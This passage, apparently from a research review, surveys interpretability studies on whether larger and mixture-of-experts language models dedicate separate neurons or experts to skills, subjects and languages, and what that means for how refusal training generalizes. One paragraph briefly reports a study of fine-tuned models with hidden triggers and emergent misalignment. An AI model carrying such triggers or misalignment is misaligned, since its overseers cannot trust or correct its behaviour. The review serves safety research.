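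The comparison is rough because the models were tested on different sets of tasks. Han and colleagues tested each model only on tasks where it got at least 60% of the pairs right, which left 35 tasks for OLMo-2 and all 46 for the larger Qwen model. It would also be easy to miss a slow trend with only six models over a fivefold range of sizes. But the figures make a steep trend unlikely, in which a model of 123 billion parameters is far more divided than a model of 24 billion.

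### Size or competence?

Han and colleagues also ran the 46 tasks on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the difference was barely significant. GPT-2 therefore separated language from the other domains, but not formal, physical and social reasoning from one another.

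This is only weak evidence that specialization grows with size, because GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks. It got 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs right, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it tended to prefer the same answer to both prompts in a pair. A model that can't add has no addition neurons for attribution patching to find. Competence, training data and instruction tuning, which GPT-2 never had, all changed along with size.

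The language tasks hint at which of these matters. GPT-2 got 77% of the language pairs right, not far below the large models' 83%, and its language neurons were already distinct. So some separation existed for the one kind of skill GPT-2 had mastered, even though GPT-2 is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six. The separation was weaker than in the large models, so size may still matter too.

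A better test would compare models of different sizes that are equally good at the tasks. For example, researchers could compare a fully trained small model with a large model from early in its training, when the two are equally accurate. If the large model still used more separate neurons for different skills, greater accuracy could not be the reason.

If competence turned out to cause the separation, each new skill might use its own neurons, whether the model gained the skill from more parameters or from better data. A developer would then have reason to check whether alignment training carries over whenever a model learns a new skill, even if the model is no larger than the last one.

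### Selective neurons from small models to large

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues compared a much wider range of model sizes by looking for neurons that recur across independently trained models. They ran two such models on the same 10 million tokens of text and measured how closely each neuron's activations in one model tracked those of each neuron in the other. If two neurons were each other's best match, they called the pair "Rosetta neurons". A neuron that appears in both models probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run.

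The researchers did this for language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, pairing models of similar size. The results fitted the formula

number of Rosetta neurons = *c* × (total neurons)^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by 60%. The pattern was absent in untrained networks, and it also vanished when the team shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's.

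The clearest evidence that size is responsible comes from Pythia, a family of open models that share their training data and method. Some sizes exist in several versions that started from different random weights. Dravid and colleagues compared two versions at each size and found that 17% of neurons in a 14-million-parameter model were Rosetta neurons (517 of 3,072). At 410 million parameters, the share was 5% (5,178 of 98,304). Both models were trained on 300 billion tokens.

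In three model families, the average Rosetta neuron was also more selective in larger models, while the selectivity of other neurons stayed close to zero. A selective neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. The selectivity measure compares a neuron's output weights with the direction for every token in the vocabulary.

As the models grew, code and mathematics also became increasingly overrepresented among the passages that most activated Rosetta neurons, while general prose and conversation declined. The team measured this in Pythia by collecting the top 20 passages for each Rosetta neuron and comparing each text type's share of those passages with its share of the text overall. Qwen2.5 showed the same shift, but random samples of other neurons did not. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture of text, so the shift there did not come from larger models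 seeing more code.

Some of these neurons are very specific. Dravid and colleagues used the activation of a single neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to pick out JavaScript from functions written in six programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on a measure that combines the share of chosen functions that were JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions that were chosen. Choosing at random scored 0.06.

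This is the best evidence that larger models are more specialized, because the Pythia models differ in almost nothing but size. But the evidence is about what neurons respond to, not which neurons a task depends on. A larger model could have more neurons for JavaScript and still use the same neurons to follow the logic of a program and of a legal argument. Dravid and colleagues didn't measure how much the neurons used for different tasks overlap at each model size, which is what matters for transfer.

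### Why selective neurons become a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues explain these trends with a model of how a network divides a limited number of neurons among its features. They rank the features by how much each helps with prediction, and assume that the importance of feature *r* is proportional to *r*^−β, with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score, *s*ᵣ. This is the strength of the feature's signal in its cleanest neuron, divided by the strength of everything else in that neuron. Training is supposed to maximize

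Σᵣ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σᵣ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*,

where *w*ᵣ is the feature's importance, *N* is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that it helps a lot to clean up a muddled feature and very little to polish a clean one.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. That makes *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ) equal for all of them, which gives

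*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff *r*₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons.

For example, suppose β is 2 and a feature needs a score of at least 3 to show up as a Rosetta neuron. In a network whose cutoff is 10, the fifth feature scores (10/5)² − 1 = 3, so five features qualify. A network with a little over four times as many neurons has a cutoff of 20, so ten features qualify and the fifth feature's score rises to 15. The larger network has twice as many selective neurons, and they are cleaner, but their share of all neurons is less than half what it was in the smaller one.

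This would also explain the shift towards code and mathematics. Rarer patterns rank lower, so they get their own neurons only in larger models. Similarly, among the networks Huang and colleagues trained, only the wide ones had room for a rare task.

The features below the cutoff are spread over the remaining neurons in mixtures that differ from one model to the next. The theory assumes that features always outnumber neurons, so the growth of this mixed remainder partly follows from that assumption. Still, the measurements also show that most neurons in large models are neither recurring nor selective by Dravid and colleagues' tests.

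These measurements complicate the idea that larger models are more modular, with a separate block of neurons for each skill. The number of neurons that fit this description grows with model size, but their share of all neurons shrinks. If the mixed neurons serve many contexts at once, changing them could carry refusal from one subject to another or cause interference.

The balance depends partly on how much each group of neurons contributes to the model's predictions. Dravid and colleagues switched off the 2,672 Rosetta neurons in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, about 7% of its neurons. This harmed its text prediction far more than switching off the same number of other neurons from the same layers. The selective minority therefore contributes disproportionately to text prediction in a small model. It is unclear whether this is also true in a large model, where the minority is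 much smaller.

### Overlap that exists before learning

Han and colleagues suggest that skills separate within models because this avoids interference. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and ran attribution patching at every step to study how the separation forms.

Some of the pattern was present before training began. Two of the 14 tasks tested whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", one with regular nouns such as "hat" and the other with irregular nouns such as "axis". In a network with random weights, these two tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons (the top 1%). The comparable figure for a related task, which put an adjective before the noun, was about 3%. Lists of neurons chosen at random would share 1%.

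A random network hasn't learned any grammar, so this overlap must come from the form of the prompts and the design of the network. Some of the overlap in trained models may have the same source. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 and comparisons of the prompts as controls, but not an untrained copy of a large model, so their results don't show exactly how much. This source probably doesn't explain all of the overlap, because in Li and Li's experiment, the overlap between the two noun tasks rose above 50% within about 80 steps, mostly in two sudden jumps.

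The separation also followed learning. Overlap grew among the language tasks, which the model was getting better at. The model had barely begun to learn the physical reasoning tasks, and for most of the run these shared no more neurons with each other than with tasks from other domains. This fits the view that competence matters more than size. But the longer run covered only 165 of the 143,000 steps in Pythia's full training, so the same model might have learned some physics later. The results also come from only two runs of one small model.

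Li and Li propose that separate neurons for physical reasoning first appear between 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They base this on second-hand evidence from Pythia's published checkpoints, and their own experiment at 2.8 billion parameters had not yet produced results. They also suspect that the model starts to learn the tasks at this size, so even a real threshold wouldn't show whether the neurons separate because the model is larger or because it is more competent.

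### Neurons with one job and several uses

The dispute about superposition affects how to interpret the neurons that Dravid and colleagues classed as unselective. Cammarata argues that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, many of the unselective neurons may have a clear function that the measure missed. For instance, a neuron that makes text more formal might affect hundreds of words slightly and none of them strongly.

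Cammarata also gives a reason to be careful when comparing models of different designs. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. A difference between an old small model and a new large one could likewise come from design rather than size. Comparisons within Pythia are less likely to have this problem.

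Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that neurons rarely do two unrelated things at once, but a neuron can still be used in more than one context, as their neuron for the name "John" shows. Tigges and colleagues describe a similar case, a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for "Tornado".

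Transfer depends on whether two contexts use the same neuron, but they don't have to use it at the same moment. If training on questions about password cracking reduced what the "John" neuron adds to the output, the model would also become slightly less likely to name John as the author of the fourth Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved have something to do with the fact. This is another reason not to use a short list of top neurons to judge how much two contexts share.

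### From skills to refusals

These studies examine skills and subjects, while alignment training mostly shapes what a model does with them. If separate skills feed into one shared decision to refuse, like the two detectors in the earlier example, their separation may do little to limit how far refusal training generalizes. But each subject might instead have its own neurons for refusing, and honesty might be divided differently from refusal.

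Han and colleagues came closest to this question with two tasks about moral and social norms. In one, the model had to say whether it was moral to let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake. Both tasks belong to the social domain, where the evidence of separation was weakest. Judging an act is also different from declining to help with it, since a model can call theft immoral and then explain how to pick a lock. Dravid and colleagues' language models had no alignment training, so their results can't show how such training uses existing neurons.

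Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with hidden triggers and some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models. They found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. If refusal training works the same way, how far it generalizes depends on which neurons it uses. Refusal could extend to many subjects if it relies on a neuron that responds to harmful intent of any kind, but not if it relies on one that responds only to toxic chemicals. Shone and Dunlap did find neurons that detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

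Attribution patching could directly measure whether refusal uses separate neurons for separate subjects if researchers scored the model's preference for refusing instead of its preference for the right answer. One prompt might ask how to poison a neighbour's dog and the other how to feed it. Researchers could build similar pairs about hacking, fraud and weapons, then compare the lists of top neurons for each subject in several sizes of one model family. If the lists overlapped heavily even for subjects whose skills use separate neurons, specialized skills would be a poor reason to expect refusal training to fail to generalize across subjects. If the lists were mostly separate, and more so in the larger models, they would support that worry much more strongly than studies of arithmetic and grammar do.

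## Whether languages share more or less machinery in larger models

Languages are convenient for studying specialization because researchers can change a prompt's wording while keeping its meaning fixed. Several groups have done this, and a few have compared models of different sizes.

### Language at the ends, meaning in the middle

In the usual picture, a transformer's first layers turn a particular language's words into concepts, the middle layers work on the concepts, and the last layers turn the result back into words. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found this pattern in four models they trained on English and Finnish. They scored each neuron by how well its activation predicted the language of a sentence. The 1,000 most language-specific neurons were mainly in the first and last few of the 24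 layers. In layers 14 and 15, close to 60% of neurons carried almost no information about the language.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that connect the two kinds of layer by moving representations between a shared space and spaces specific to each language. Other studies found a less clear division between layers. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), language-specific neurons were sparse in the early layers and concentrated in the later ones. Arora and colleagues found them throughout a model as it produced antonyms in several languages, and no single neuron controlled the output language. The middle layers are therefore more shared across languages than the first and last layers, but they still contain some language-specific neurons.

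### The opposite of "small"

In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced the learned features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and led the model to answer in that language.

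In the full paper, Anthropic tested this account by changing one part at a time. When the team replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it had been prompted. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

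The languages shared only part of the machinery. Of the 27 features in the groups the team labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. The synonym features also had to be six times as active as in the original prompt, so they probably captured only part of the mechanism. The features for largeness acted more directly on English words, while answers in other languages depended more on additional language-specific features.

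To measure how common such sharing is, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

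Anthropic attributes the difference to scale, but it compared only two models, which may also differ in their training data. The team extracted features from each model separately, so a better extraction from one could change the measured overlap. Even if size is the whole explanation, two models aren't enough to show whether the trend continues.

### Newer models or larger ones?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models using English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. They use "neuron" broadly, for any row or column of a model's parameter matrices. A neuron is related to a language if removing it noticeably changes the model's output on text in that language. Their measure of sharing is

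shared ratio = neurons related to all six languages / average number related to one language but not to all six.

The ratio rose steadily with each generation, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. Within groups like this, its correlation with the models' multilingual ability averaged 0.92. The models in each group are about the same size, so the increase must come from something else that changed between generations, such as the amount or quality of the training data. A developer's newer models are often also larger, so sharing could rise with each release even if size contributed nothing.

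The shared neurons also became more important. In the Qwen1.5 models, removing a shared neuron harmed text prediction about as much as removing one that wasn't shared. In the Qwen2.5 models, it often did several orders of magnitude more harm. Some of this harm may have little to do with shared concepts, because a few neurons are essential for processing any text. For this reason, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons from their own analysis in *Decodable But Not Detachable*.

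There is slight evidence that model size matters too. Chen and colleagues chose Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters as examples of low, medium and high scores on this measure of importance. But the largest comes from a different release, so only the two smaller models differ from each other mainly in size.

Another limitation of the shared ratio is that it treats a neuron that serves five of the six languages the same as one that serves a single language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found many neurons that serve small groups of languages, such as French and Spanish, or Vietnamese, Chinese and Japanese. In all three models it examined, more of the neurons for Chinese belonged to such a group than to Chinese alone. Training in Chinese might therefore affect Japanese much more than Swahili, but the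 shared ratio would not show this difference because it counts only neurons that serve all six languages.

### How sharing develops during training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked how much machinery languages share during pretraining in BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models with published checkpoints. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and translated sentences about them into many languages. For each language, they listed the 500 neurons whose activations best separated sentences containing a concept from sentences without it.

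Early in training, different languages shared few of their top neurons for the same concept. By the end, two languages shared about a sixth of them in the 560-million-parameter model, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Most of this overlap was in the middle layers.

The researchers then activated the neurons they had found for "earthquake" in Spanish sentences and let the model write freely. After 10,000 training steps, it wrote mostly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes but usually in English. The neurons had come to represent the concept without tying it to Spanish.

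Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity causes this change, because a model without room for separate versions of "house", "casa" and "Haus" has to merge them. If they are right, a larger model would have less need to merge and might share less. Yet the same trends appeared in BLOOM's 7.1-billion-parameter model, which is more than 12 times as large. The comparison covered only the direction of the trends, so the larger model could still share somewhat less.

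Another possible cause is translated text in the training data, which might teach a model that two sentences mean the same thing. Leino and Tiedemann tested this with their four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. Pairs of translated sentences made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. By the end of training, the proportion made almost no difference to the number of neurons whose activity barely depended on the language. The model trained without pairs had 50,716 such neurons out of 132,096, and the model trained with the most pairs had 50,696.

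The translated pairs may have accelerated sharing early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of moderately language-specific neurons. But adding a little translated text to pretraining probably won't make alignment training carry over much better across languages. The experiment covered only one pair of languages and one model size, and ordinary web text may already contain enough translations to have the same effect.

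Leino and Tiedemann also found that the number of language-specific neurons dropped early in training and then grew until the end, while the middle layers remained shared. A model can therefore gain specialized neurons without losing shared ones, so counting specialized neurons is a poor way to predict whether training in one language will affect another.

### Verb agreement in 29 languages

The broadest comparison of circuits, by Gidi and colleagues, covers subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six models from five families. Twenty-four of the languages mark person and number on the verb, English does so only in the third person singular ("she speaks"), and Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't.

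When the team swapped in a head's output from a run with the right subject, it measured the effect in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the increase in the score of the right verb ending. Minimal-pair recovery depends on the gap between the scores of the right ending and the wrong one:

recovery = (gap after the insertion − gap before it) / (gap with the right subject − gap before it).

For example, the Spanish verb "meter" (to put) becomes "meto" after "yo" (I) and "metes" after "tú" (you). Suppose that after "tú" the model gives "-o" a score of 3 and "-es" a score of 5, so the gap ("-o" minus "-es") is −2, and that after "yo" the gap is 4. If inserting one head's output raises "-o" to 6 and leaves "-es" at 5, the gap becomes 1 and minimal-pair recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. If another head raises both endings by 3, its target-logit recovery is also 3, but its minimal-pair recovery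 is zero because it makes verb endings in general more likely without helping to choose between them.

Scoring every head this way gives a map of the important heads for each language. The researchers correlated the maps within each model, where 1 means the same heads matter to the same relative degree and 0 means the maps are unrelated. Among the languages with grammatical agreement, the average correlation was 0.59 for minimal-pair recovery. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which forms the researchers compared, and individual pairs of languages varied much more. Sharing was weaker for target-logit recovery, which also picks up heads that do other things.

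How similar two languages' maps were depended on the grammatical operation. The maps for languages with agreement were much more similar to one another than to the maps for languages without it. In all six models, the English map was closer to the maps for languages with agreement when the verb had to change than when it didn't. *The Same but Different*, an earlier study of English and Chinese, also found evidence that models use the same circuit when two languages share a grammatical process.

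If this holds beyond grammar, two languages could share the parts of a model that recognize a dangerous request but use separate parts to phrase the refusal. Because sharing would then vary from step to step, a single figure for how much machinery English and Thai share would be of little use for predicting how far safety training generalizes.

Gidi and colleagues tested 12 models in 16 languages, including five sizes of BLOOM from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three of Qwen2 from 0.5 billion to 7 billion, and two of Gemma 2. They found that similarity rose with size in some model families but levelled off or changed only modestly in others. Better task performance in a language didn't reliably go with more sharing either, so competence alone doesn't explain the pattern. In a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, similarity tended to rise during pretraining.

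These results count against the idea that circuits for different languages steadily separate as models grow. They also suggest that later training leaves the shared circuits mostly intact, since training five models to follow instructions did not consistently change how similar their circuits were across languages. However, the study covered only one grammatical process and only prompts that the models completed correctly. It also examined only attention heads, not the feed-forward neurons that most studies of specialization have examined.

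### Evidence for stronger separation

Armstrong and colleagues did look at feed-forward neurons, and their results seem to favour the opposite conclusion. They recorded how active each neuron was on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in three models. For each of the four, they then switched off the 2% of neurons most skewed towards it. Predictions in that language became far worse, while the others hardly changed. Loss in the targeted language rose by an average of 1.82 nats in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.19 in one with 3 billion and 3.37 in one with 7 billion. A rise of 1.82 nats divides the typical probability of the right next token by about 6, and a rise of 3.37 divides it by about 29.

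Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more heavily on their language-specific neurons. But the three models come from different families (Qwen, Llama and Mistral), so they differ in many ways besides size. One language also accounts for the high average at 7 billion parameters. Damage to Chinese in the Mistral model was 8.58 nats, so the other three languages averaged only about 1.6, which is lower than the smallest model's overall average.

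The lists of neurons for different languages barely overlapped, largely because of how the neurons were selected. A neuron that is unusually active on Spanish compared with the other three languages is unlikely to be unusually active on Chinese too. Damage to text prediction would not rule out shared concepts, because a model that can no longer produce Chinese words will predict Chinese badly even if it still understands the sentence. Many of the Spanish and Chinese neurons were in the final layers, where the parts that produce words are usually thought to be.

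The same method found no strong specialization by academic subject. None of the more than 900,000 neurons in the three models had over 60% of its activity on any one of four subject groups, such as biomedicine or the humanities, while about 1% passed that threshold when the comparison was between languages and code. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different skills, but they selected neurons by their effect on the answer and used different tasks. Questions about biology and law may use mostly the same neurons to process English but depend on a few separate ones for their answers.

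### Whether shared parts lead to shared abilities

Parts shared across languages matter for alignment only if they affect what a model does. According to *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025), larger models represent the same content more similarly in different languages, but this makes their answers more consistent only to a limited extent. Among the models it examined that generate text one token at a time, the larger ones recovered consistency in the middle layers but then hit a bottleneck in the last layer.

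Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* why the usual benchmarks can exaggerate progress. A larger model knows more in English, so it gets more answers right in Swahili even if the fraction of its English ability that carries over stays the same. They asked each question ten times in a source language, usually English, and ten times in each of the other languages. They then fitted a line through the success rates and used its slope to measure carry-over. With a slope of 0.8, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time in English would answer it correctly 40% of the time in other languages.

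OpenAI's open models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters had the same slope, about 0.82, on facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. The larger model answered more of the translated questions correctly (25.4% versus 18.0%) only because it knew more in the source language. On a broader knowledge test, the slope rose from 0.58 in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 0.77 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that carry-over improves with size, but more slowly than raw scores suggest.

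*ATLAS* (2025) measured how much pretraining on one language helps with another, which is closer to the transfer that alignment training needs. The benefit was greater in larger models, though the increase was modest for pairs of languages that help each other. This result, like the influence results of Grosse and colleagues, fits the rival view better than the worry about specialization.

### The first link, and the languages it leaves out

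The claim that larger models are more specialized has little support for languages. Comparisons within a model family mostly show that sharing stays level or grows with size, and the main evidence against this comes from three unrelated models. But the studies that compare internal parts across model sizes stop at about 9 billion parameters, except for Anthropic's, whose model sizes are not public. The Wikipedia result also suggests that gains may level off, so it would be risky to assume that much larger models share far more.

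*Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined toxicity detection, which is closer to safety than grammar or general knowledge is. It identified the learned features that best detect toxic text in each of several languages. The overlap between languages was somewhat stronger and more stable in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. It was highest among European languages and much weaker between distant ones. Recognizing toxic text in two languages with the same features would help refusal training carry over from one to the other, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model refuses in both.

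This evidence is weakest for low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data and are where developers most need alignment training to carry over. Gidi and colleagues kept a language only if a model completed enough prompts correctly and its verb forms split into tokens in a suitable way. This excluded five languages, including Irish and Welsh, and the original list had no African languages. Anthropic's test used English, French and Chinese. Chen and colleagues included Swahili, but their shared ratio combines it with five other languages.

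In the BLOOM experiments, Riemenschneider and Frank activated concept neurons they had found using Swahili text. The model produced almost no Swahili at any stage of training, and tended to express the concepts in English or Chinese instead. Swahili sentences could therefore activate neurons for a concept without those neurons making the model produce Swahili words.

For refusal training, recognizing a dangerous request in Swahili matters more than being able to write Swahili, because a model that recognizes the request can at least refuse in English. But if the request only weakly activates the parts of the model that languages share, as in the earlier Swahili example, English training may do little. To find out whether larger models fix this, researchers would need to take the same harmful requests, written in Swahili, Yoruba and English, and measure how strongly they activate shared features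 across several sizes of one model family.

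## Mixture-of-experts models, where specialization is built in

Most of the models described so far are dense, which means every token passes through every feed-forward neuron. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few experts, so different tokens use different parameters by design. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the dominant way to build large language models. If specialization blocks transfer in any kind of model, it should do so in this kind.

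### How a router chooses

In each layer, a small component called the router scores every expert for the current token. If **x** is the token's vector and **w**ᵢ is the router's list of weights for expert *i*, the score is *z*ᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **x**. In a common version, the router selects the *k* experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

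where the sum covers only the selected experts. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those experts produce:

**y** = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(**x**).

For example, suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the router selects the first two, leaving the others unused. The selected experts' weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first would add 3 to some entry of the token's vector and the second would subtract 1, the layer adds 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.92 to that entry.

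The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several groups have studied, has 48 layers with 128 experts each. Each token goes to eight experts in each layer, so the model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token. Some other models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing.

### Experts that the training data miss

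A training step on the token in the example would change only the first two experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives this from the output formula, showing that a selected expert's gradient is proportional to its weight *g*ᵢ and an unselected expert's gradient is zero. Other tokens may still train the unselected experts. *MESH* (2026) explains that, over a whole batch, an expert's gradient adds up contributions only from the tokens routed to it, whereas a dense layer learns from nearly all tokens.

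An expert that the router never selects for the alignment data therefore gets no gradient from that data, and by the first-order rule it can't carry a change from one context to another. Attention layers and shared experts still can, because they process every token.

Complete neglect is probably rare. If Qwen3-30B-A3B used its experts evenly, each would receive one token in 16, or 62,500 out of a million. Even an expert that the router chose for one token in 10,000 would receive 100. The more realistic problem is that two contexts use the same experts to very different degrees. Suppose English requests send 10% of their tokens to one expert and 1% to another, while Swahili requests do the reverse. If each token pushes an expert equally hard in the same direction, the transfer ratio through these two experts is

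(0.10 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10) / (0.10² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.2.

With identical routing it would be 1.

Training can also change the router. *MoRE* (2026) notes that the prediction loss reaches only the selected experts' scores, while the penalty often added for uneven use of experts reaches all experts' scores. Raising an expert's score for one token also raises it for tokens with similar vectors. Alignment training could therefore change behaviour in an untrained context by sending tokens there to different experts, even if the experts themselves didn't change.

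### Subjects, tokens or tasks

Analyses of early models such as Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, suggested that routing mostly followed particular tokens and syntax rather than subjects like medicine or law. Reports on models with many small experts, such as OLMoE with 64 per layer, described experts that specialized in broad subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) review both sets of findings in *The Expert Strikes Back* and consider them incomplete.

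The researchers had a language model label hundreds of experts based on the passages where each contributed most. Many had narrow functions, such as completing chemical suffixes like "-amine", closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, or handling Iranian provinces and counties. The researchers then wrote new prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The router consistently used each expert on prompts that matched its label, but left it out 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts.

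An expert can also specialize in several unrelated subjects. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found the 20 learned features that best predicted whether the router would select that expert. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. On average, an expert's features fell into 11 groups, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 17 if the features were random.

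Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this mixing. Unrelated subjects rarely appear together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. The penalty for using experts unevenly also pushes the router to spread a batch of similar text over many experts. The mixing matters for alignment training because two subjects can share an expert without sharing any computation inside it.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron inside the experts of six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the expert's routing weight. They kept the top 6.25% of neurons for each of nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while different groups shared 15% to 24%.

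These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. A subject's neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. Among neurons on only one group's list, 66% to 83% were in experts that held an unusually large share for that group. Those experts made up 13% to 23% of all experts, and the routers tended to send more of the group's tokens to them. A study of whole experts could therefore find either a preference for one subject or a mixture of subjects, depending on how it measured specialization.

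Task format also mattered. Within the same subject or language, free-form and multiple-choice text shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Training a model to behave well in conversation might therefore miss some neurons it uses in other kinds of task.

Alignment training seems to leave most of this organization in place. In two model families, OLMoE and Instella, the ranking of neurons by contribution changed more when the models first learned from demonstrations than in the later stages of post-training. The correlation between successive versions was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella for the first stage, and above 0.99 in both for the later ones. But a neuron can keep its rank while its effect on the answer changes, so stable rankings don't mean that alignment training did little.

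### Where languages share experts

Bandarkar and colleagues compared routing in four models on the same passages in English and 12 other languages. The models generally routed different languages to different experts in the first and last layers but to similar ones in the middle. This resembles the pattern in dense models. The exceptions were mostly languages in which a model performed very poorly. For Bambara, a West African language, routing differed from that for English in all layers.

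The models were better at understanding languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. To test whether routing was part of the cause, the team raised the routing scores of middle-layer experts that the models used for English maths questions. After tuning the method for each model, they improved average maths accuracy in ten other languages by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. gpt-oss-20b's accuracy in Swahili rose from 52% to 62%. So the models already had useful experts that they weren't selecting often enough in some languages.

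Subjects showed the opposite pattern, though more weakly. Routing for maths and medicine differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers. Routing may therefore vary most by subject in the same layers where it is most similar across languages. If so, safety training on English chemistry questions might generalize more easily to French chemistry questions than to English questions about hacking.

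*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of each group of layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers identified experts dominated by a single language, then prevented the router from selecting them. The table shows the model's accuracy on maths questions in a language when that language's experts were blocked.

| Language | All experts available | Early experts off | Middle experts off | Late experts off |
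|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

Processing Swahili and Bengali depended heavily on language-specific experts in the network's early and late layers. English alignment data would rarely train those experts, which matters most if the ones in the late layers help produce refusals as well as words.

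### More experts and larger models

Herbst and colleagues found that neurons were more likely to represent a single concept in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a sixteenth. But these models differ in many other ways, and the researchers reported the best expert they found for each concept, which favours models with more experts to search.

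Zhou and colleagues' results from six models similarly hint at an effect of size. They measured how strongly routers favour experts rich in a group's own neurons. This preference was 19 to 26 percentage points in three Qwen models with 30 to 35 billion parameters, and 14 in OLMoE, which has 7 billion. But it was only 4 in an older Qwen model, so the difference could come from newer training methods rather than size.

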